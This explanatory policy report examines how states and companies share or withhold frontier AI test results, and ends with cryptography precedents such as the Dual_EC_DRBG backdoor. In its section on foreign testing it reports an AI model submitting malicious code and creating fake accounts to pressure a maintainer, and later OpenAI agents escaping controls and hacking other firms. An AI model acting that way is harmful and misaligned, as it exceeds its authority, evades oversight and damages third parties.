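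| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and anti-satellite weapons: states considered limits but agreed none |

States can accept intrusive inspections, as they have for nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. But nuclear plants are few and isolated, and a visit to one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear programme, but they did not mention any risk to their armed forces. West Germany eventually accepted inspections.

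Space technology moved in the opposite direction. When the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, satellites had few uses and American intelligence could tell them apart, so the treaty had no verification provisions. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Between 1978 and 1989, the superpowers tried and failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration gave two reasons: nobody could verify a ban without inspections, and inspections would reveal too much.

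The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited the same missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites could already see the main Soviet launch sites in 1962, but analysts couldn't tell space rockets from missiles because both used the same boosters and pads. Later, the Soviet Union put its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed above ground. Both explanations could be partly true, but Vaynman and Volpe's implies that better surveillance of AI will not help much if civilian and military systems remain identical.

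The two researchers count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, and five as neither supporting nor contradicting it. These figures deserve some caution, because the researchers both rated the technologies and judged whether the outcomes fitted. The category with the worst prospects, which they call the "dead zone", contains only five episodes. One is the motor car, where the lack of a treaty proves little because they record no sign that states ever considered a limit. Another is biological weapons after 1953, which states did ban, though without any means of verification.

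### Where does AI belong?

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look the same as civilian AI, with any difference hidden in the code, and they expect AI to be built into so many other systems that access to it would expose other secrets. They conclude that attempts to control it face "insurmountable challenges" and suggest that states limit one another's use of AI instead of possession of it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly rates AI's civilian and military uses "inseparable", although this is its author's own assessment.

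AI is not among the study's 24 technologies, which are all weapons or the vehicles that carry them, so this verdict on AI is a forecast. For comparison, Vaynman and Volpe's appendix rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They leave such technologies out of the count because states had little interest in limiting them. The lack of treaties on computer chips is therefore almost no evidence of whether states could agree on AI if they wanted to.

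Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, named the paper *The GPT Dilemma* after the problem that general-purpose AI models strengthen both a country's economy and its armed forces. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help army medics decide whom to treat first, and a customer-service model could analyse intelligence. Adapting a model costs far less than training one, so a state can quickly convert a civilian model to military use.

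Hickey thinks distinguishability varies with the stage of development. He rates it very low for algorithms, low for training data, and low to medium for computing power. He rates it high for hardware, because a missile or a drone still looks like one whatever software it runs. He expects distinguishability to fall as models become more general. In 2024 he thought armed forces had integrated such models only to a very limited extent, but that judgement will probably soon be out of date.

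Integration is a greater obstacle to setting standards than low distinguishability. If a government's own hackers use a version of a commercial model, even the developer's civilian test results reveal something about the government's capabilities. Low distinguishability causes so much trouble for arms treaties because the parties have to establish whether a state is secretly doing something forbidden. A standards committee that wants to know how test scores relate to dangerous capability doesn't have to find out who is using a model for what.

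Dual use can also encourage secrecy because officials who cannot tell which results are militarily useful may find it safest to withhold all of them.

Hickey's discussion of test results suggests that they are easier to share when the model is publicly available. Anyone can test such a model, so sharing the results would generally reveal no trade secrets or sensitive intelligence. Results from unreleased and military models are harder to share. Hickey gives the example of a state that discovers its model can track a mobile nuclear missile launcher. The state would be unlikely to publish that result, because its enemy would then move or disguise its launchers differently.

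### When better monitoring means better spying

Satellites eased this trade-off for missiles, but Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI may make it worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China each declare every AI training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. To check a declaration, the monitor might ask how many chips there are, how the operator connects them and how heavily it uses them. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

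AI makes such inferences easier. A single figure may be harmless, but an analyst with a good model could work out a laboratory's schedule by combining a series of figures with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. The inspected state must also consider what a rival with better models might extract from the same data in five years. The same problem applies to standards, because an average score reported every three months shows how fast a developer is improving, even if one score reveals little.

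Daley describes the result as a feedback loop. A state that fears espionage gives less access, which leaves the other side more uncertain about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

The numbers above illustrate the loop. Suppose better analysis raises the holder's loss from 0.5 to 1.0 per unit of detail. The holder cuts its offer to 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the drafters need. Some drafters then suspect it is hiding something and ask for 0.8, so the gap grows to 0.3.

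The amount of proof required is partly a political choice, as Daley shows with an example from 1963. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from seismologists, who could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. A drafting committee's minimum of 0.6 would also be a judgement, and members who disliked the standard could always argue for a higher minimum.

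The loop is plausible, but Daley does not measure it, and it need not always run in the same direction. Better analysis can also let drafters work with less detail. If they needed 0.4 instead of 0.6, the holder could supply that even at a loss of 1.0 per unit. The direction depends on whether new tools improve the drafters' use of limited data faster than they improve a spy's. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* makes the related point that a monitoring tool helps most when its owner can prove to the other side that the tool collects only what they agreed. Engineers are working on ways to confirm a claim about AI without revealing the data behind it, but Daley considers it unproven that these methods would withstand a determined state.

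### Where AI is easier to observe than biology

AI is in one respect easier to control than biological weapons, although people who doubt that states can control it often compare the two. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes this comparison, noting that the ban on biological weapons is difficult to verify. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen in equipment that also makes vaccines or beer, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which need a lot of power and cooling and come from a few suppliers. Daley therefore places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology.

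Researchers have begun to work out what outsiders could check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI, and notes that other researchers see computing power as a promising target. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three goals: locating the computers, confirming that known computers are not running a large training job, and confirming that reported test results are genuine.

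Only the last of these goals would help standard setters much. A satellite can find a data centre, but it cannot show how well the model inside can break into other computers. Computing power is also only loosely connected to capability. Better algorithms produce stronger models from the same chips, and Daley points out that a model can gain new abilities by spending longer on each answer, without a new training run. Being able to see data centres therefore helps arms controllers more than it helps a committee that needs information about capabilities.

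For standard setters, the closest equivalent to a satellite is a model that anyone can use, especially an open-weight one, because testers can remove its safeguards. Testing such a model avoids the trade-off, just as counting battleships did for the great powers. The trade-off remains only for what outsiders cannot reach, such as unreleased models, the developer's own attacks on its safeguards and classified military versions. These gaps matter because a threshold based on released models may be out of date by the time a standard appears.

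### A standard asks for less than a treaty

Writing a standard also takes less information than verifying an arms treaty. Treaty inspectors need precise facts about particular sites to catch a violation in time to respond, whereas drafters of a standard can work with old, anonymous averages. A committee can correct a mistake by revising the standard, but a state that overlooks a secret nuclear weapon may not get another chance. A standard can also leave out military systems. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear deal between the United States and Iran provided for thorough monitoring of civilian plants but none of military bases, and they suggest that a deal with complete access might have been impossible.

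Two other differences, however, make information harder to share with standard setters than with treaty inspectors. Inspectors report to a few governments, while a draft standard may also reach rivals and criminals. The holder of the information also usually gains less from a better standard than from a treaty, which may spare a state an expensive arms race, so it will accept only a smaller loss in return. The analogy suggests that states could share enough to write many standards, though probably not enough to set thresholds for the capabilities that their armed forces value most.

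Checking whether a particular model meets a standard is much closer to an arms inspection, because the assessor has to examine the model itself. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are safer when civilian firms own the site and play no part in national security. A developer that sells only to businesses fits that description, but if a developer also works for the armed forces, its government is more likely to object to foreign assessors.

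### Would a state that expects to win have any reason to join?

All these arguments assume that both sides would like a deal if they could find a safe one. Daley says he assumes this without proving it. His agreement would work best if neither country could be sure that a temporary lead would last. A state that expected its lead in AI to become permanent and decisive would not want to warn its rival about its progress, because that would give away the surprise on which its advantage depended.

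Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a leading state a reason to cooperate anyway. He models an agreed pause in AI development between the United States and China. The pause would benefit both sides by lowering the risk of a catastrophe and saving development costs, and the leader would stay ahead while it lasted. In his example, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped, because the follower would have less left to copy as it closed the gap.

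The agreement holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a side that cheated could catch up faster, and the other would have less time to react. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring each month. In Gan's example, the agreement can last for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

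Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the secrets it might expose, which are Coe and Vaynman's main concern. If those secrets were worth as much to each side as the monitoring cost, including them would be roughly like doubling the cost, and there would be no agreement. His figures are also illustrative. They are based on a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a leader that thought the risk was 1 per cent would see much less reason to pause.

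A confident leader's decision to join therefore depends largely on whether it fears its rival or the technology more. The same is true of standards, although they require the leader to give up much less. A leader that expected to win might still share test methods and advice on safeguards, since an accident with a rival's model could harm its own people. It would have the least reason to share results from its strongest unreleased model, but the committee would need those results most if it wanted the standard to cover the next generation of systems.

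## What have governments and companies withheld so far?

The history of arms control suggests that states will guard their newest and most capable AI systems most closely. The US government did so in 2026, and for a time it kept some American models even from Britain, a close ally. Much of what the public knows about such withholding comes from journalists quoting unnamed officials. Nearly all of it concerns the United States, and Chinese practice is much harder to document.

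### Access before the restrictions

A year earlier, outside access was growing. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had voluntarily opened their systems to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Government testers attacked the systems' safeguards so that the companies could strengthen them.

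In April 2026 AISI showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. No other government body outside the United States received Mythos for safety testing, according to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Britain planned to publish guidance that July on best practice for evaluating models. It could share test methods with its allies, but it had no right to give them access to Mythos.

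### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It used *export controls*, which restrict the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

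The government's stated reason was that users might jailbreak the models, tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, says the restrictions in effect banned foreign users. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites a Bloomberg report that they covered any foreign national, which would presumably include a French engineer in California as well as one in Paris. Anthropic suspended both models for everybody, perhaps because it could not quickly check its customers' citizenship.

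Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a member of the House of Lords saying on 16 June that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to react. In the same debate, a British minister said AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had used Mythos and Fable before their release.

A serious jailbreak is a good reason to take a powerful model offline until the developer fixes the problem, but a ban based on nationality is an odd response because American criminals can use jailbreaks too. Officials may have been worried mainly about foreign governments. Or they may just have used the power they already had, since export law lets the Commerce Department act quickly against foreign access but gives it no general authority over sales to Americans.

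For 19 days, the Commerce Department's ban stopped outsiders from running their own tests on Anthropic's best models, although the department was restricting the use of a product and nobody had asked it for test results. A government cannot withdraw an open-weight model in the same way, because people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

### The American testing framework

That June, President Trump also signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. FAS, an American science policy organisation, explains that the order assigns a small group of national security officials to build classified tests for cyber capability. A model that reaches a classified threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to it before they first release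 it to others. The order contains no public definition of a covered model, and agencies decide internally which "trusted partners" may use such models early.

The scheme is formally voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) notes that an earlier draft had a much longer review period. Lawfare nevertheless describes the scheme as a licensing system in practice. It cites the export controls on Anthropic and the government's request that OpenAI limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model, which OpenAI agreed to do.

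At the start of July, officials and the companies were negotiating voluntary standards that would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad. Stan reports that the Financial Times expected an announcement within a week or so. Many details were still confidential in August, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026). By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

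Governments have good reasons to classify the tests themselves, since published questions can lose their value or help attackers. A published threshold could also show foreign intelligence services which abilities American officials consider dangerous.

But large developers will gradually learn where a secret threshold is by submitting models, while universities, smaller companies and standards committees will not. Suppose the limit on a cyber test is 60, and a developer has models that score 55, 58 and 63 on its own version of the test. If the government asks for early access only to the third, the developer can infer that the limit lies between 58 and 63. If a standards committee then sets its own limit at 80, the developers' delegates may realise that this is far above the government's figure but be unable to say so.

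The government could classify the questions and still publish other parts of the framework, such as the procedure, the time limits and the grounds on which a company may appeal. An attacker would learn very little from these. Officials may have other reasons for withholding them, but have not made those reasons public.

### Britain loses early access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with relaxed safeguards, and only for approved members of Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity consortium. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given the model to American testing bodies but not to AISI. According to Kelly, Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a group of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.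 AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the Financial Times report in the House of Commons.

Three weeks later, the restriction turned out to be wider. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models. A British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg.

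A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI had access to Mythos and Fable before their release earlier in the year, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Perhaps American agencies had already finished with those models by then; if not, the policy was newer than the official implied.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), without immediate confirmation from the White House or the companies. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for it privately.

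*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. Neither Reuters nor Butcher mentions whether AISI received Mythos 5.1 itself after the policy changed.

Nobody appears to have used legal force in this episode. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and press accounts describe only a request from the White House. But the Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market that June, so the company had good reason not to treat the request as optional.

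Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, testers at Britain's AISI could use it like any other customer. But they had lost the time before release, when a developer can still fix what testers find, and probably the chance to test with the safeguards switched off. Mythos 5.1 had no public version for them to test instead.

### The case for letting American agencies go first

US officials said they wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable because a model that is very good at breaking into computers can show a government where its networks are weak, but repairs take time. If another organisation runs the same model before the repairs are finished and its findings leak, attackers will learn about flaws that are still open. Each extra organisation with access makes a leak somewhat more likely. American officials also know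 much more about security in their own agencies than in AISI.

Foreign testing of strong models also carries some risk even if nobody leaks anything, although the officials Politico quoted did not mention this. In July 2026, in one of AISI's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI had left internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. AISI said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

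But Britain and the United States run much of the same software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's pre-release evaluations found dozens of vulnerabilities, and fixing those may protect Americans too. Keeping British testers out gives American agencies a head start on repairs, but it could also leave some flaws undiscovered for longer.

The protection may be weak in any case. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a foreign spy could steal a model more easily from the company that built it than from AISI, which can test the model remotely without holding its weights.

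The longer American agencies spend testing a model first, the less time Britain's AISI has to test it before release. If a developer sets aside 30 days for government testing before release and American agencies take 10, AISI can have the remaining 20. If they take all 30, AISI has no time before release, even though nobody has formally excluded it. Testing at the same time would avoid this, but American agencies would lose their head start.

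None of this would delay a standards committee much, since it can work with six-week-old results. The interruption mattered far more to people trying to find and fix flaws before a particular model came out.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

Seven weeks after the reported reversal, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the pace of AI development. Downing Street published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November. The directors believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain". They also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much stronger systems.

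In the passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI's main worry was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. This worry shows why access matters, because an institute can't measure that trend by testing a finished model. It would need to know how much of a company's research AI now does, how quickly that share is growing and how the company checks the work. The quoted passages don't mention access to models, so they don't show whether the October arrangement has held.

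Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that companies hold much of the best information on automated research. It recommends that they disclose how much of their research is automated, their policies for managing the risks, and any related incidents. A rough percentage for automated research would help few criminals, unlike the details of a cyberattack, but a rival could learn a great deal from it about how fast the company expects to move. Companies therefore probably withhold it more often for commercial reasons than for public safety.

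Burnham told MPs that he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, and his principles for it included transparency and independent verification of AI development. Both would require frontier states to let other countries see more than they do now.

### An incident that emerged in stages

Companies have also been slow to disclose failures. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running escaped its controls and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that agents began escaping controls inside OpenAI in May and started hacking other companies in July. They say that OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and that an August investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed that events were considerably worse than the first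 announcements implied.

These writers campaign against the development of superhuman AI, so they are not neutral judges of OpenAI's motives. A company may also know less during an investigation than it later appears to have known. In the first days after a break-in, even experienced security teams often underestimate how far the intruder got. But if OpenAI knew in May that agents were getting out, the gap between May and the end of July is harder to explain this way. By September, in a letter published by UK Parliament, the House of Commons science committee was asking ministers what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

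The Trump administration's AI task force also said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. These reports may never reach a standards body, but someone outside the company could at least use them to compile statistics.

### What companies leave out of their own documents

When they release a new model, most frontier developers publish a *system card*, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. These documents can run to hundreds of pages and still omit basic facts about how the company made the model. OpenAI set this pattern with its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety together as its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which facts it would have published if it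 had had no competitors.

Companies also choose which models to publish a card for, and when. In spring 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available several weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. No law then set the timing or contents of these cards, although disclosure laws have since begun to do so.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement of these gaps. It scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each kind of information the developer discloses. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself (including its capabilities, risks and safeguards) and what happens after release. Companies could submit their own reports, and when they did not, the researchers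 went through public documents.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 13 companies an average score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

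Part of the fall probably comes from changes to the index. The researchers had revised the indicators and added companies, some of which scored very badly, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The ranking is more informative. IBM does not build the most capable models, so rivals have less to gain from its secrets, and its high score is consistent with the idea that companies that are not in the lead lose least by being open. But xAI and Midjourney scored equally badly while competing in very different markets, so a company's competitive position clearly doesn't explain everything.

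The total score has limited value for standard setters because an indicator about labour practices counts as much as one about dangerous capabilities. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the statement is true or detailed enough to use. A developer could earn the point for publishing a risk evaluation and still leave out how many attempts the model had at each task, without which the evaluation result is hard to interpret.

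### What is known about China

Chinese developers publish some things that American ones withhold. Several of the best-known Chinese developers release their models' weights. DeepSeek also published a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* in 2025 explaining how it trained its R1 reasoning model. But DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored below average on the transparency index.

The Chinese government collects more technical information about generative AI services than it publishes. The main rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Article 19 lets officials ask the provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms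 work. It also requires officials to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. The Administration publishes lists of the services it has registered, but not their security assessments.

However, China has published numerical limits in technical documents. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, tells providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 at random. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The questions mainly cover political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The document warns providers that people may use AI to write malware or make biological weapons, but it sets no test for either. A regulator loses little by publishing a limit on what a chatbot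 may say, but a limit on the chatbot's ability to attack computers would be much more sensitive.

Chinese researchers, like American ones, have published some work on dangerous capabilities. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, among other risks, and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

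Beyond this, public sources reveal very little about China's strongest unreleased models or what its armed forces and security services know about them. They also don't show whether the Chinese government has ever asked a developer to keep a model from foreign testers. The White House's request became public because officials in Washington and London talked to reporters, which Chinese officials rarely do about such requests. The lack of similar reports from China is therefore only weak evidence that no similar requests have been made there.

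### How many of these cases concern standards?

The table sorts the cases by why outsiders needed the information or access. It includes the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026, whose details they have restricted.

| Case | What the holder kept back | From whom | What outsiders needed it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, June 2026 | Use of two released models | Foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | Testing and ordinary use |
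| US testing framework | The cyber tests and the threshold | The public, including standards committees | Setting a threshold |
| Mythos 5.1 | Any access to the model | AISI | Testing |
| White House request | Early access to new models | AISI | Testing before release |
| OpenAI's escaped agents | The extent of the incident | Other companies and the public | Warning |
| Cryptography findings | Details of the weaknesses | Most outsiders | Warning and repair |
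| Company documents | Training data, computing power, usage | Everyone outside the company | Several purposes, including standards |
| Chinese security assessments | What providers tell the regulator | The public | Checking compliance |

Only the American framework clearly concerns the writing of a standard. Officials are choosing tests and a threshold for dangerous cyber capability, as the committee in the cyber example must do. The omissions from company documents partly concern standards. The other six cases are about testing, release, compliance or warnings, and two of them, Mythos 5.1 and the White House request, may be parts of a single policy.

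None of the eight cases involved a standards committee asking for specific results and being refused. That doesn't prove that governments and companies would cooperate if asked. The American committee on frontier AI invited its first participants only in June 2026, so it has had little time to ask for anything. Refusals are also unlikely to make the news, because a delegate who declines to explain a number in a working group attracts much less attention than a government that takes a product off the market.

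Restrictions on testing can still affect standards later, because an institute that sees only released models has less up-to-date evidence to give the drafters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer assume it will get early access, and they want it to develop other work, such as setting requirements for private testing firms.

The classified threshold will probably harm standards more than the September restrictions, although it has caused much less public argument. AISI's exclusion lasted a few weeks, and a committee could have waited for it to end. The administration has given no date for publishing any part of the framework, so committees may have to write their own thresholds without knowing whether the US government's is higher or lower.

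## What happened when secrecy and export controls met earlier technical standards?

The American government's classified threshold for cyber capability has precedents in cryptography, the design of codes that protect data. For about fifty years the US National Security Agency (NSA) has helped write public encryption standards, often without explaining its advice. The agency has a conflict of interest, because a standard that nobody can break helps it protect American communications but makes it harder to read foreign ones.

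### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for a cipher that could protect sensitive but unclassified data. IBM submitted one, the bureau consulted the NSA, and the result became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

IBM had planned to use a 64-bit key (the secret number that locks and unlocks a message), but the NSA pushed for 48 bits and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys per second, which they thought a government could afford. It could try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours. Trying every 64-bit key would have taken about seven months, and every 48-bit key less than five minutes.

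Anyone could see that the key was short and argue about it. The *S-boxes*, eight small tables that scramble the data, were harder to judge because the standard contained the tables but not the designers' rules for choosing them. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables that only it could use.

Critics who suspected that the S-boxes, or substitution tables, in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) had been deliberately weakened were wrong. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir published a powerful new attack, differential cryptanalysis, which they describe in full in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993). DES resisted it surprisingly well. Small changes to the S-boxes would have made DES much weaker, so its resistance was unlikely to be luck.

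### How differential cryptanalysis works

The attack is statistical, as Schneier explains in *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis*. The attacker collects a great many messages and their encrypted versions, and uses them to work out the key.

The attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in a particular pattern of bits. DES mixes in the key by flipping some bits, and it flips the same ones in both messages, so the attacker knows the messages still differ in the same places without knowing the key. For example, 1010 and 1001 differ in their last two places. A key of 0110 turns them into 1100 and 1111, which also differ in their last two places.

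The S-boxes do change the difference, but unevenly. Each takes in six bits and puts out four, so there are 16 possible output differences. If these were equally likely, each would occur one time in 16, but in a real S-box some input differences lead to one particular output difference as often as one time in four.

DES repeats its scrambling for 16 rounds, and an attacker can chain together the likely outcomes of each round to predict how a pair of messages will differ near the end. When a pair follows the predicted path, only some key values fit the output. The attacker counts how often each value fits, and after enough pairs the right one stands out.

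Getting enough pairs is difficult. The best pattern for DES survives two rounds about once in 234 attempts, and the attack needs it to do so six times in a row, which happens about once in 234⁶, or 160 trillion, attempts. In practice the attack takes about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages of eight bytes each, or more than 10¹⁵ bytes. Few victims would encrypt that much text for an attacker, so trying every key was more practical.

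### Why the designers kept quiet

IBM's designers had known about the attack since 1974. Coppersmith, one of the designers, disclosed this twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, which described the safeguards the team had built in from the beginning. IBM and the NSA had discussed whether to publish the design rules. They decided that publication would reveal the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and would cost America some of its lead over other countries in cryptography.

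Accounts differ on how much the NSA contributed to the strength of DES. In its official history, the agency says it helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes, whereas people at IBM insisted that the work was theirs. Coppersmith was hardly neutral, since a disclaimer quoted in *DES strength against attacks* (1994), a mailing-list post about his article, notes that he had helped design the S-boxes and had strong opinions about DES. But outsiders have attacked the design for decades, so people can judge its strength without taking anyone's word for it.

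DES is therefore good evidence that people with secret knowledge can improve a public standard without revealing that knowledge. But the same secrecy left other designers' ciphers vulnerable. Differential cryptanalysis broke FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, with at most a few thousand chosen messages. Its designers might have prevented this if they had known what IBM knew.

An unexplained rule is also hard to maintain. Suppose an AI security institute tells a standards committee to give each model twenty tries at a cyber task, for a reason it cannot disclose. The committee may accept the advice, but five years later, new delegates who want cheaper tests could cut the number to five without knowing why it was set at twenty.

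### Dual_EC_DRBG

Thirty years after DES, another unexplained choice turned out much worse. Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can often work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, and ISO had also adopted it.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a kind of equation whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Call the points *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number, *s*. At each step it outputs most of *sQ* and uses *sP* to form its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points made *P* equal to *eQ*, and remembered *e*. That person can take an output and multiply it by *e*:

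*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

This gives the generator's next secret number, which determines all its later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Nobody else can find *e* from the points, and the standard did not explain where the points came from.

At a conference in 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that the method could contain a backdoor. They had not shown that anyone held the key to it, and the method stayed in the standard. RSA Security, an American company, used it as the default in a popular software library until 2013. That year, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden strongly suggested that the backdoor was deliberate. NIST told people to stop using the method and withdrew it in 2014.

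The damage from Dual_EC_DRBG reached other standards. In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices, and American delegates proposed them to an ISO/IEC committee. Delegates from several countries, including close allies such as Germany and Japan, wanted a fuller explanation of the design than they were getting, and some brought up Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA dropped the weakest versions, but the committee still abandoned the project in 2018. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full versions of either cipher, so the committee may well have rejected sound ciphers. A different ISO/IEC committee adopted both for radio tags.

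### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

The NSA also supplied the elliptic curves in a widely used American standard for digital signatures, which NIST published in 2000. Each curve came with a *seed*, an apparently random starting number. The designers put the seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, and used the result to define the curve. This prevented the NSA from picking a weak curve and working backwards to a seed, but the agency could still have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

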